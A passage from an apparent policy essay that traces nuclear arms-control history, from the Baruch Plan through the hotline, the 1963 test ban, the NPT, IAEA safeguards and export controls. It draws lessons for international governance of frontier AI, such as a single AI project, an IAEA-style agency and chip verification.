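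The report had some weak points. It relied on "denatured" fuel, which is uranium or plutonium mixed with another isotope to make it useless in a bomb. The board conceded that a capable country might reverse the process, other scientists attacked the idea within weeks, and denaturing never worked as hoped. The board also avoided saying what would happen to existing bombs. It said control of raw materials had to come first, but left the order of most later steps to negotiation. In a report that Soviet officials could also read, it reassured Americans that their country would still be ahead if the plan collapsed halfway, because the bombs and plants would still be on American soil.

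### Baruch's terms and Gromyko's answer

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the report. He kept the Authority but left more of the mining and refining to private companies. He also made two changes that dominated the debate.

Baruch wanted certain punishment for any country that broke the agreement. Under the UN Charter, each of the five great powers could veto enforcement in the Security Council, so he proposed removing that veto for atomic violations. In his speech of 14 June 1946 (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), he argued that there was no time for a long debate because a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months.

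Baruch also specified that the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its remaining know-how only after the control system was working and the penalties were in place. But the Authority would need a full account of the world's uranium from the start, so the Soviet Union would have to reveal its resources before the United States gave up its bombs.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a draft convention that reversed the order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. They would then pass laws against violations within six months, according to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report held by the National Library of New Zealand. Two UN committees would work on sharing information and preventing misuse.

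| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plants that could make bomb material** | The Authority owns them | The Authority owns or manages them | No international ownership |
| **Response to a violation** | Other countries act, alone or together | Agreed penalties, with no veto | National courts and the Security Council, with the veto |
| **American bombs** | Timing left to negotiation | Given up once controls and penalties work | Destroyed within three months |

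At first Gromyko said governments would punish violators within their own borders. By the end of July, according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*, he had told a private meeting that the Security Council could impose sanctions too. But the Soviet Union would have kept its veto over those sanctions, and he still thought the Americans greatly exaggerated the value of inspection.

On 30 December 1946 the commission approved the main American principles by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. It could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto, so the abstentions in effect killed the plan. The Soviet Union's stated objection was that the plan did not prohibit the bomb, according to the US Energy Department history in OSTI's *International Control*. The commission's report did include a ban, but only as part of a complete control treaty,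 as Columbia Journalism School's *1946* explains. Talks continued into 1948. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, near the early end of Stimson's range.

### Why the plan failed

One explanation is that Stalin was going to build a bomb whatever the Americans offered. He committed fully to the project after Hiroshima and opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. Memories that old are weak evidence by themselves, but documents from the time support his account. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* describes how Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think agreement was possible or even desirable. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that Stalin was unlikely to accept any form of international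 control.

But Gromyko also said that Stalin knew Truman would not give up American bombs. If so, Stalin's determination depended partly on what he expected of the United States, and a critic can argue that Baruch's terms confirmed that expectation.

Some historians go further and say that Washington wrote those terms to be refused. Zaidi and Dafoe cite the historian Shane Maddock, who argues that Baruch designed the plan as an obvious propaganda ploy. They find that by mid-1946 the administration had lost any hope of agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. Baruch's team would accept a deal only if it required no real American concessions. But *The Baruch Plan*, a House Foreign Affairs Committee study published in the 1970s, calls the plan an early and serious attempt at control. Lilienthal's board certainly believed in its own proposal, which was the source of most of Baruch's plan.

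The charge of deliberate sabotage is therefore too strong. Baruch had other reasons for his changes, including vanity, sympathy for private business and a wish to limit the American loss if Moscow cheated. But he did ensure that the United States would lose little if the plan failed, and he spent much of his effort on the veto, which mattered little. Acheson, Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, then Truman's commerce secretary, all saw that the veto would be irrelevant in a crisis, because if a great power broke the treaty and began making bombs, the others could go to war without the Security Council's permission.

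The dispute over sequence was much harder to solve. Wallace told Truman that the Soviets had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of their research and American ignorance of their uranium. Baruch was asking them to give up both before the United States decided whether to go ahead. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, asked why the Americans could go on making bombs for most of the transition. Under Gromyko's sequence, the United States would have destroyed its bombs first, and the Soviet Union could then have gone on building its own behind closed borders. Each government was offering a sequence that let it back out with little loss after the other had made the first sacrifice.

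Opening the plants to inspection was also dangerous for the Soviets. A survey good enough to reassure Washington would have given American bombers a list of targets, and some American generals and columnists were openly recommending a preventive strike. The United States also had something to hide, since its military planners assumed in January 1946 that they could use 196 atomic bombs, when the country had about seven. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

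Espionage probably mattered least. The exposure of a Soviet spy ring early in 1946 alarmed Americans, many of whom believed that a single "atomic secret" was the key to the weapon. But the Acheson–Lilienthal report and Baruch's speech came after the exposure, so it did not stop the United States from making an offer. Historians disagree about how much it hardened American policy. Spying may have had more effect in Moscow, because the Soviet government had less to gain from an offer to share knowledge it was already stealing.

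Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that the plan would have failed even without one or two of the causes. They doubt that better staff work or clearer proposals would have saved the plan. That would have taken a much larger change, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or rough military parity, which would have made an even trade easier to find. They also warn that this was a single case, and that historians know far less about Soviet decisions than American ones. On the available evidence, Stalin's determination and the quarrel over sequence together seem to have been enough to defeat the plan, and giving way on the veto would not have removed either.

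### A single project for frontier AI

Several writers have revived the idea of international ownership for AI. In April 2023 the investor Ian Hogarth, who soon afterwards led the British government's AI taskforce, described an "island" in the Financial Times. Researchers would build the most powerful systems only inside one highly secure facility, and every other attempt would be illegal. Products could leave the facility once their makers had proved them safe. Later that year Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else and share the benefits. Companies could still make systems for particular tasks.

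Both schemes follow Lilienthal's reasoning. If only one body may train the largest models, anyone else's training run is a violation, and inspectors do not have to judge what the model is for. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds that Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) explicitly return to the Acheson–Lilienthal idea. They admit that it would require countries to give up much of their sovereignty and has no modern precedent, but they argue that emerging technologies may require governance on that scale.

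*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) gives the most practical answer to who would own such a project. It proposes copying Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its partners founded in 1964 to own a global satellite network. The American share began at about 61 per cent and later fell. Intelsat shows that governments can jointly own a valuable and strategically important technology, and that the leading country can gain from doing so. But the Soviet Union stayed out and set up a rival network, Intersputnik, with its allies. A majority American share may persuade Washington to join an AI project, but it is also the most likely reason for Beijing to refuse. Hatz reports a similar warning from Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), who think Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed to cement American dominance. They expect rivals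 to see any AI scheme that locks in one country's lead as unfair.

Sequencing an agreement is easier in one respect for AI than it was for the bomb. In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, so the two sides could not make equal reductions. The United States and China both have advanced models and large data centres, and they could in principle shut down matching shares of their computing power on the same day. That is closer to the parity that Zaidi and Dafoe thought might have helped. Matching cuts would still preserve an American lead, and a list of data centres could serve as a list of targets for sabotage, much as a survey of Soviet plants would have.

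Transferring the models themselves would be harder than transferring bombs, because a trained model is a file, and a government or company could give the project one copy and keep another. The MAGIC proposal does not solve these problems, because it deliberately sets aside whether a moratorium is politically feasible and how to write the rules for enforcing it. Methods of checking AI agreements may improve, but much of the quarrel in 1946 was over who would submit to checks first.

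A monopoly also needs a firm line between what it owns and what everyone else may do. Zaidi and Dafoe note that control is easier when dangerous and productive uses can be separated cleanly and verifiably, and the failure of denatured fuel shows the difficulty when they cannot. The line between a narrow AI system and a dangerous general one is even less clear. Companies use the same chips for both, and better methods let them do more with the same computing power, so a limit that is safe one year may be too loose the next. Baruch expected this problem with atomic energy and wanted the Authority to keep revising its definitions. An AI authority would have to do so quickly and against the interests of companies that have already spent hundreds of billions of dollars, whereas in 1946 the American government owned the plants it was offering to transfer.

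Espionage could be a bigger threat this time. Hatz describes the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that key ideas would leak even under security as tight as the wartime bomb laboratory's, leaving rivals close behind. A single AI project would gather the most valuable ideas in one place, with staff from many countries. Its supporters could reply that member countries have less reason to steal what they already own, but this doesn't apply to countries outside the project.

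Supporters have replies to the charge that this is naive. The Acheson–Lilienthal report went from a board of consultants to the basis of official American policy in three months, and Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that a frightening new technology can make radical proposals respectable. In *Cold War to Code War*, ControlAI, a campaign group that Miotti founded, accepts that the Baruch Plan failed because countries resisted giving up power, but it calls the power they surrender in arms control largely symbolic and says new agreements should make the surrender easier. Fear did lead the United States to propose a plan in 1946, but it did not get Stalin to accept it. Soviet leaders would hardly have considered it symbolic to open their uranium mines while the Americans kept their bombs.

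The UN dissolved its Atomic Energy Commission in 1952. In 1957, countries set up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but they gave it much weaker powers than the Baruch Plan had proposed and left the dangerous plants in national hands. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (Signore Galilei, 2026) suggests that for superintelligence, too, partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than one powerful monopoly.

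## The Moscow–Washington hotline and the 1963 test ban

The Baruch Plan would have required the United States and the Soviet Union to settle almost everything about the bomb at once. Their first nuclear agreements, reached in 1963, covered far less. In June they agreed to install a teletype line between their capitals, and in August they agreed with Britain to stop testing nuclear weapons anywhere except underground.

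Both agreements followed the Cuban Missile Crisis. In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba, and President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade to stop more weapons from arriving.

### How long a message took

On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to Kennedy suggesting a way to end the crisis. If the United States promised not to invade Cuba, Soviet ships would carry no more arms there and Soviet military specialists would have no reason to stay. A messenger delivered the letter to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m., according to the *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962). The embassy's translation is timed at 7 p.m., which was noon in Washington. According to another copy of the cable, *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), it went to the White House at 9:15 p.m.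 Washington time, about eleven and a half hours after the messenger reached the embassy.

The next day, Moscow radio broadcast a second letter, in which Khrushchev also demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's advisers had to guess which letter reflected Soviet policy. When Khrushchev announced on the radio on 28 October that he would withdraw the missiles, Kennedy replied at once, before the official text had reached him (*Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*, 1962). Radio was faster than diplomatic channels, but the whole world could hear each offer, which made it harder for either man to back down. The Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled that he sent his coded reports home by commercial telegraph and that a messenger collected them by bicycle.

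Delay was only part of the problem. The Office of the Historian's *Cuban Missile Crisis* suggests that the flurry of messages may have made it hard for the two leaders to understand each other's intentions, and a faster line could not fix that.

### A line for emergencies

Both governments had already proposed better communication between leaders, but as part of rival plans for complete disarmament. The Soviet Union would not separate the idea from the rest of its programme, according to the State Department's account of the *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. In December 1962 the United States offered a list of measures that the two sides could adopt one at a time. Moscow accepted the communications link in April 1963, and the two governments signed the agreement on 20 June. In *Nuclear Hotlines* (2020), Miller, a security scholar at Harvard, calls it their first bilateral arms control agreement.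 The line opened on 30 August.

The hotline used teletype machines, which print typed messages at a distance, rather than telephones. A cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki connected the machines, and a radio circuit through Tangier served as a backup. Each side wrote in its own language and the other translated, which, as Crypto Museum notes, reduced misunderstandings and gave the recipients extra time to interpret a message. A message took a few minutes to arrive. Each embassy delivered its own country's encryption tapes to the terminal in the other capital, so neither government had to reveal the ciphers it used elsewhere.

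The American terminal is in the Pentagon's command centre, with links to the White House and the State Department. Teams of two have staffed it in eight-hour shifts, with an officer fluent in Russian to translate and a non-commissioned officer to look after the equipment. Both sides test the line every hour. The first American test message was the typing exercise about the quick brown fox, and the Soviet operators replied with a poetic description of a Moscow sunset. According to the U.S. Army's *Hotline, now 50 years old, continues to promote dialog with Russians*, one American operator sent passages from a geography schoolbook because they tested the equipment without risking propaganda or offence.

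Washington and Moscow first used the hotline in a crisis in June 1967, when Israel went to war with Egypt, Syria and Jordan. Washington backed Israel and Moscow backed the Arab states. President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged twenty messages while they tried to arrange a ceasefire. Johnson used the line to explain American fleet movements and to assure Kosygin that he, too, wanted Israel to stop.

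The hotline did not always have a calming effect. On 10 June 1967, Kosygin told Johnson that his information about an Israeli ceasefire in Syria was wrong. He threatened military action within hours and warned that it could lead to a clash and "a grave catastrophe". Johnson responded by moving the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. The crisis eased partly because Israel had finished capturing the Golan Heights and was ready to stop. Miller concludes that at one critical moment the hotline made the crisis worse. He also points out that neither leader used it in the tense weeks before the war, when there was more time to prevent the fighting. In 1971, Kissinger used it during the war between India and Pakistan "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow.

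Still, a threat that arrives in minutes leaves time for a reply, and both leaders in 1967 had a reason to find one. The hotline is much less useful when one side wants the crisis to continue. Experts also doubted that it would survive anything beyond a very limited nuclear exchange, so it might fail when leaders needed it to stop a war.

### Rules for accidents and for warships

The 1963 agreement left each government to decide what counted as an emergency. On 30 September 1971 the two sides named some of the occasions on which they had to communicate, and agreed to add satellite circuits to the hotline. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* sets out the following duties:

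| What happens | What each side must do |
|---|---|
| An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war | Notify the other immediately. The weapon's owner must also try to make it harmless or destroy it |
| Warning systems detect unidentified objects, or show signs of interference, and this could create a risk of nuclear war | Notify the other immediately |
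| One side plans a missile launch beyond its territory in the other's direction | Notify the other in advance |
| Any other unexplained nuclear incident occurs | Act so as to reduce the chance of misinterpretation. Either side may give or request information |

Each side also promised to maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use, improving them "as it deems necessary". Nobody would inspect those safeguards, and the agreement set no penalty for failing to notify the other side of an incident. The system relied on self-interest, because a government that has lost control of a weapon wants its rival to know that it is not attacking.

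Self-interest gives a country less reason to report a false alarm once the danger has passed and only the embarrassment remains. In November 1979 American warning computers displayed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training exercise by mistake. Officers recognised the error within minutes. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, complained to President Carter about the danger several days later, after the press had reported the alarm. Americans could argue that a mistake they had caught so quickly created no risk of war and required no notification, but that left the country with the faulty system to judge how dangerous the fault had been. The United States and China will need to address the same problem in the AI incident channel they announced in September 2026.

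American and Soviet warships shadowed and harassed each other at sea, and sometimes collided. The United States proposed talks in 1968 and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970. Naval staffs then negotiated the Incidents at Sea agreement in two nine-day sessions. Smith, in *Incidents-At-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, says they worked quickly because their discussions were practical and away from political attention. John Warner, the American navy secretary, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

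The rules apply whenever the two fleets meet on the high seas. Ships must stay far enough apart to avoid collisions and must not manoeuvre in ways that hinder the other side's formations. They must also avoid manoeuvres in busy shipping lanes with traffic separation schemes, and surveillance ships must keep a safe distance from the vessels they watch, as Raynova (2016) explains in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*. Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. The navies exchange information about collisions and other incidents through their attachés, and agreed to meet every year to review how the rules were working.

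A captain can see whether another ship has come too close, so the navies needed no inspectors. Neither navy had to give up a ship or stop spying. Eleven other NATO members eventually signed similar agreements with Moscow. The United States and China did not sign a maritime safety agreement until 1998, when they agreed to hold consultations.

### How the test ban became partial

The campaign against testing began with fallout, the radioactive debris that an explosion throws into the air. On 1 March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific exploded with a force of 15 megatons, about two and a half times what its designers expected. Fallout sickened people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. Indian Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru called for a halt to testing within weeks. Later in the decade, scientists in St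 Louis began collecting baby teeth to measure strontium-90, a radioactive element that settles on pasture, passes into milk and lodges in bone. The danger to their children gave parents who had never thought about missile strategy a reason to oppose the tests.

Scientists also organised across the Cold War divide. In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein published a manifesto asking researchers to discuss the danger of nuclear war together. Twenty-two researchers, including Americans and Soviets, met in July 1957 at Pugwash, the Nova Scotia village that gave the Pugwash conferences their name. Participants attended as individuals, although the Soviet members could not easily ignore their government.

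In the summer of 1958, government experts from both blocs met in Geneva to work out how to verify a complete test ban. They concluded that a worldwide network of about 170 land stations, with some ships, could identify most underground explosions down to about 5 kilotons, a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The three nuclear powers then opened treaty talks and stopped testing, Britain and the United States at the end of October and the Soviet Union a few days later, after two last tests. This moratorium was voluntary and had no inspectors.

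The technical agreement soon weakened. Data from American underground tests that autumn showed that explosions produced fainter signals than the Geneva experts had assumed and were therefore harder to tell from earthquakes. In 1959 American physicists calculated that a country could muffle a blast, perhaps 300-fold, by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. Supporters of a ban doubted that anyone would dig such a hole in secret, but opponents now had a scientific reason to demand more inspections.

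At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. The Soviet Union broke the moratorium on 1 September 1961. Two months later it exploded the largest bomb in history, at about 50 megatons. The United States resumed underground testing within two weeks of the first Soviet test, and atmospheric testing the following April. American critics of the moratorium concluded that Moscow had prepared its tests while the talks continued. But neither side had signed anything, so the Soviet Union had broken no treaty.

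By early 1963 the dispute over a complete test ban had narrowed to the number of on-site inspections each year. The United States had reduced its demand from 20 to seven, and Khrushchev had offered two or three. He believed an American negotiator had told a Soviet colleague that a few would be enough, but the negotiator denied saying this.

The number of inspections could matter, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose instruments record 70 shocks a year that might be explosions, and five of them are secret tests. If inspectors choose at random, seven inspections give them a 42 per cent chance of visiting at least one test site, while three give them 20 per cent. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, complying became the better choice once the chance of catching a cheat exceeded a third, so seven inspections would be enough and three would not. Under other assumptions, seven and three could both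 be enough or both be too few, and real inspectors would start with the most suspicious shocks. Compromise was also politically difficult, because Khrushchev saw inspectors as potential spies and many senators thought even seven inspections too few.

At the Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed getting round the problem with sealed automatic seismographs, or "black boxes", which could record shocks on Soviet territory without foreign staff. That December, Khrushchev offered to accept three of them. This is good evidence that informal meetings can bring a technical idea to governments, but Washington still wanted inspections as well, and Khrushchev soon withdrew his offer to allow them.

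The two sides settled for a ban on the tests they could already check. An explosion in the atmosphere spreads debris across borders, where aircraft can collect it, and distant instruments can detect blasts underwater or in space. Eisenhower had proposed an atmospheric ban in 1959, and Kennedy and the British had offered a wider partial ban in 1962, but Moscow had refused both. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev accepted a partial ban. Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July and finished ten days later.

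The Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater, as well as underground explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. It contains no inspections, and a party may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. Permitting other underground tests made detection of violations much more likely. It also reduced the gain from cheating, since a country could legally test a new warhead underground. In the earlier example, reducing the value of undetected cheating from 5 to 4.5 lowers the chance of detection needed for deterrence from a third to a fifth.

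The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19, with 25 Republicans in favour and 8 against. Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, had been sceptical, but his eventual support helped win over others, much as Vandenberg's had in the 1940s. The physicist Edward Teller, who had helped design the hydrogen bomb, testified against the treaty because he thought it would hold back research on missile defence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, accepted it on conditions: an extensive underground testing programme, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests and better detection.

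### Habit or substitute

The ban greatly reduced fallout, but France and China did not sign it. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. China, which exploded its first bomb in October 1964, condemned the treaty as an attempt to preserve a nuclear monopoly.

The 1963 test ban did little to slow the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out about two-thirds of their nuclear tests after signing it, nearly all of them underground. The Soviet arsenal grew from roughly 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986. Governments did not agree on a treaty banning all tests until 1996, and that treaty has never entered into force.

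Supporters of small agreements expected them to lead to larger ones. Kennedy (1963) called the hotline "a limited but practical step" and hoped that broader measures would follow. The test ban came within seven weeks, the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and limits on strategic forces in 1972, but this sequence is limited evidence that the hotline led to them. The powers had been negotiating over tests since 1958, so the hotline is unlikely to have taught them how, and the Cuban missile crisis helps explain both agreements of 1963. In 1971, the much larger talks on strategic arms led to smaller agreements, when working groups attached to them produced the accidents agreement and the improved hotline. The Incidents at Sea agreement is better evidence that a small agreement can build a habit of cooperation, because the two navies had to keep meeting, and American and Russian delegations were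 still marking its anniversary together in 2012.

Critics argue that the partial test ban took the place of a complete one. A complete ban was probably out of reach in 1963, because Khrushchev had withdrawn his offer of inspections and the Joint Chiefs opposed ending underground tests. Even if Moscow had agreed, Kennedy would have struggled to win two-thirds of the Senate. The criticism is stronger for the years that followed. Once the fallout had gone, most voters had lost their main reason to care about testing, while the laboratories kept the money and the underground programme that the Joint Chiefs had demanded in return for their support.

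## The Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors and control of supplies

The 1963 test ban did not stop any country from building a bomb. The superpowers tried to keep the number of nuclear states small through the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in 1970.

### What each side got

The treaty allowed the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) to keep their weapons but not to give them to anyone else. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. In return, they kept the right to civilian nuclear technology, and all members agreed to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though the treaty set no deadline. India called the treaty discriminatory and refused to sign.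 France and China joined only in 1992.

Washington and Moscow agreed on the treaty's central articles while they were arming opposite sides in Vietnam. Moscow worried most about West Germany. The United States had been planning a NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles, with West Germans among the crews. The talks made little progress until Washington dropped the plan. Moscow in turn tolerated the American nuclear weapons already in Europe, which stayed under American control.

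The superpowers also gave up very little under the treaty. The Baruch Plan would have taken away their bomb plants, but the NPT let them keep expanding their arsenals. Hatz reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both gained from keeping the weapons from everyone else. Mutual vulnerability did not require equal forces, because the Soviet Union could devastate American cities before its forces matched America's. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that a similar agreement on AI is likely until the leading powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like.

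Countries with nuclear-armed enemies needed protection as well as a promise of reactors. NATO members and Japan could give up the bomb because the United States had undertaken to defend them, and Moscow's allies had little choice. The guarantees also gave Washington leverage, and in the 1970s it pressed South Korea to abandon a secret weapons programme by putting American protection in doubt. Israel, India and Pakistan had no comparable guarantee, never signed the treaty, and built weapons. But a guarantee was not always necessary, since Sweden dropped its own bomb project in the 1960s while officially neutral. A weak guarantee could be worse than none. Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its soil in 1994 in exchange for written assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, and Russia invaded it twenty years later.

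In March 1963 Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There are nine today: the original five, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before it joined the treaty. The treaty explains only part of the difference between Kennedy's figures and today's. He was arguing for a test ban and describing what might happen without one, and some countries that could have built a bomb never wanted to. Still, the treaty made it easier for a government to forgo the bomb, because it could expect its neighbours to do the same and inspectors to check that they did.

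### How inspectors count uranium

Safeguards begin with a declaration, in which each non-nuclear member gives the IAEA a list of its nuclear material and the design of every facility that handles it. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, a government must provide preliminary information on a new facility as soon as it decides to build one, so that inspectors can plan where to measure.

The operator then keeps accounts, which the IAEA likens to those of a bank. For each area of a plant, inspectors take the opening stock, add what came in, subtract what went out and compare the result with what is there. They count fuel rods, weigh containers and take samples. Between visits they rely on tamper-proof seals and cameras. Each year the IAEA evaluates all this and decides whether it can conclude that a country's material has stayed in peaceful use.

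Measurement error limits how well accounting can detect theft. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1 per cent. Its records could be off by 80 kg, enough for several bombs, even if nothing had been stolen. Seals and cameras are therefore most important at the largest plants.

The IAEA decides how often to inspect using two estimates. One is the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a bomb. The other is how long a country would need to turn each material into weapon parts.

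| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20 per cent or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Either of these as a pure compound, such as an oxide | As above | 1–3 weeks |
| Either of these in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months |
| Low enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

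An inspection goal sets how likely inspectors should be to notice the loss of one significant quantity within a given period, so it is in effect a target for d, the chance of catching a cheat in time.

The quantities are partly political. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Energy Department uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, and the agency is chronically short of money. Critics cited in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* want the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium cut about eightfold, to roughly 1 kg and 3 kg. If they are right, a country could divert enough for a bomb even while the IAEA met its official target.

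### Iraq's second programme

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and inspectors regularly visited its declared sites without finding anything missing. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers. They found that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium by several methods, including a magnetic process that the United States had used during the Second World War and then largely abandoned. Some of the work had taken place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a site that inspectors had been visiting. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq had also started a crash project to make a bomb from reactor fuel that was under safeguards.

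The inspectors had checked Iraq's accounts competently, but Iraq had left a whole programme out of them. According to NTI, South Africa's disclosure of its dismantled bombs and North Korea's false declarations also showed that the old system was too weak. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model Additional Protocol, an agreement that is optional for each country. Governments that sign it also report related activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, usually on 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for traces of enriched uranium.

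The IAEA reports that by mid-2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force and 144 of them also had an Additional Protocol. The countries with nuclear weapons accept much more limited safeguards. *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, in Nuclear Engineering International, explains that the five original nuclear powers voluntarily offer selected sites for inspection, while India, Israel and Pakistan allow inspections only of particular items and facilities.

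The IAEA also cannot punish anyone. Its board of 35 countries, 13 of them chosen for their advanced nuclear technology, can only refer a violation to the Security Council, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). In 2002 an Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme. Inspectors confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations, and sanctions followed. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its programme and closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions, but the United States withdrew from the deal in 2018 and Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021. In November 2025, five months after military attacks on Iranian nuclear sites, the head of the IAEA (2025) said inspectors had returned to many undamaged facilities but had not resumed full inspections.

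### Refusing to sell

Inspections work better if countries that want to cheat also struggle to buy equipment. In 1949 the United States and its European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), whose members kept lists of goods they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. Its best-known failure came in the early 1980s, when a Toshiba subsidiary and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg sold a Soviet shipyard computer-controlled equipment for milling submarine propellers. American officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines, though Soviet designers were already trying to reduce the noise, partly because Americans spying for Moscow had revealed how easily the US Navy could track Soviet boats.

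CoCom closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has no enforcement powers, and each member decides how to apply its control lists. Wasil and colleagues note that Russia, a member, has used the unanimity requirement to obstruct updates, so other countries now coordinate new controls outside the arrangement.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group began after India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The founding members, including the Soviet Union, agreed to sell sensitive nuclear goods only under safeguards. After the discoveries in Iraq, the group extended its controls to ordinary industrial equipment that could help make a bomb. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had taken centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, still supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea through middlemen and small workshops, including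 a factory in Malaysia. Western governments stopped a shipment to Libya in 2003 and broke up much of his network.

Both CoCom's controls and those of the Nuclear Suppliers Group leaked. CoCom members withheld technology from their rival, while the Nuclear Suppliers Group brought the rivals together to withhold it from others. Ferguson's proposal that the United States and China should keep models as powerful as Mythos from spreading resembles the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whereas American chip controls have so far been almost entirely like CoCom's.

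### An IAEA for AI

In 2023 OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, suggested that the world would eventually need something like an IAEA for superintelligence. This agency would inspect and audit any project above a threshold of capability or compute. Other proponents whom Hatz reviews also want such an agency to set standards, do technical research and help countries use AI safely.

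Critics in the same review point to the IAEA's trouble with enforcement and to the difficulty of monitoring software that changes quickly and runs in many places. Private companies also lead the field, and governments have no shared view of the danger like the one that followed Hiroshima. Hatz cites Baker (2023), who replies that verification could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons if inspectors focus on chips and governments develop the methods in advance. Inspectors would then count hardware, much as the IAEA counts uranium, without having to understand every model.

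This is a good reply to the complaint about software, but Sastry and colleagues (2024) identify two ways in which chips differ from uranium. Chips are not radioactive, so a hidden stock is harder to detect. And once someone publishes a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can copy them without owning the chips used to train it.

Nuclear safeguards fall mainly on countries without nuclear weapons, but an AI agency would have to start by inspecting the United States and China, neither of which accepted that burden under the NPT. The NPT's bargain is also hard to copy. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, which Hatz describes, tries to copy it by having participating states regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely and jointly restrict supplies to states that stay out. Smaller countries might well accept such terms, but they would still want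 to know who would protect them from the kind of powerful AI they had promised not to build, and no one has offered the equivalent of the American guarantee to Japan.

### Controls on advanced chips

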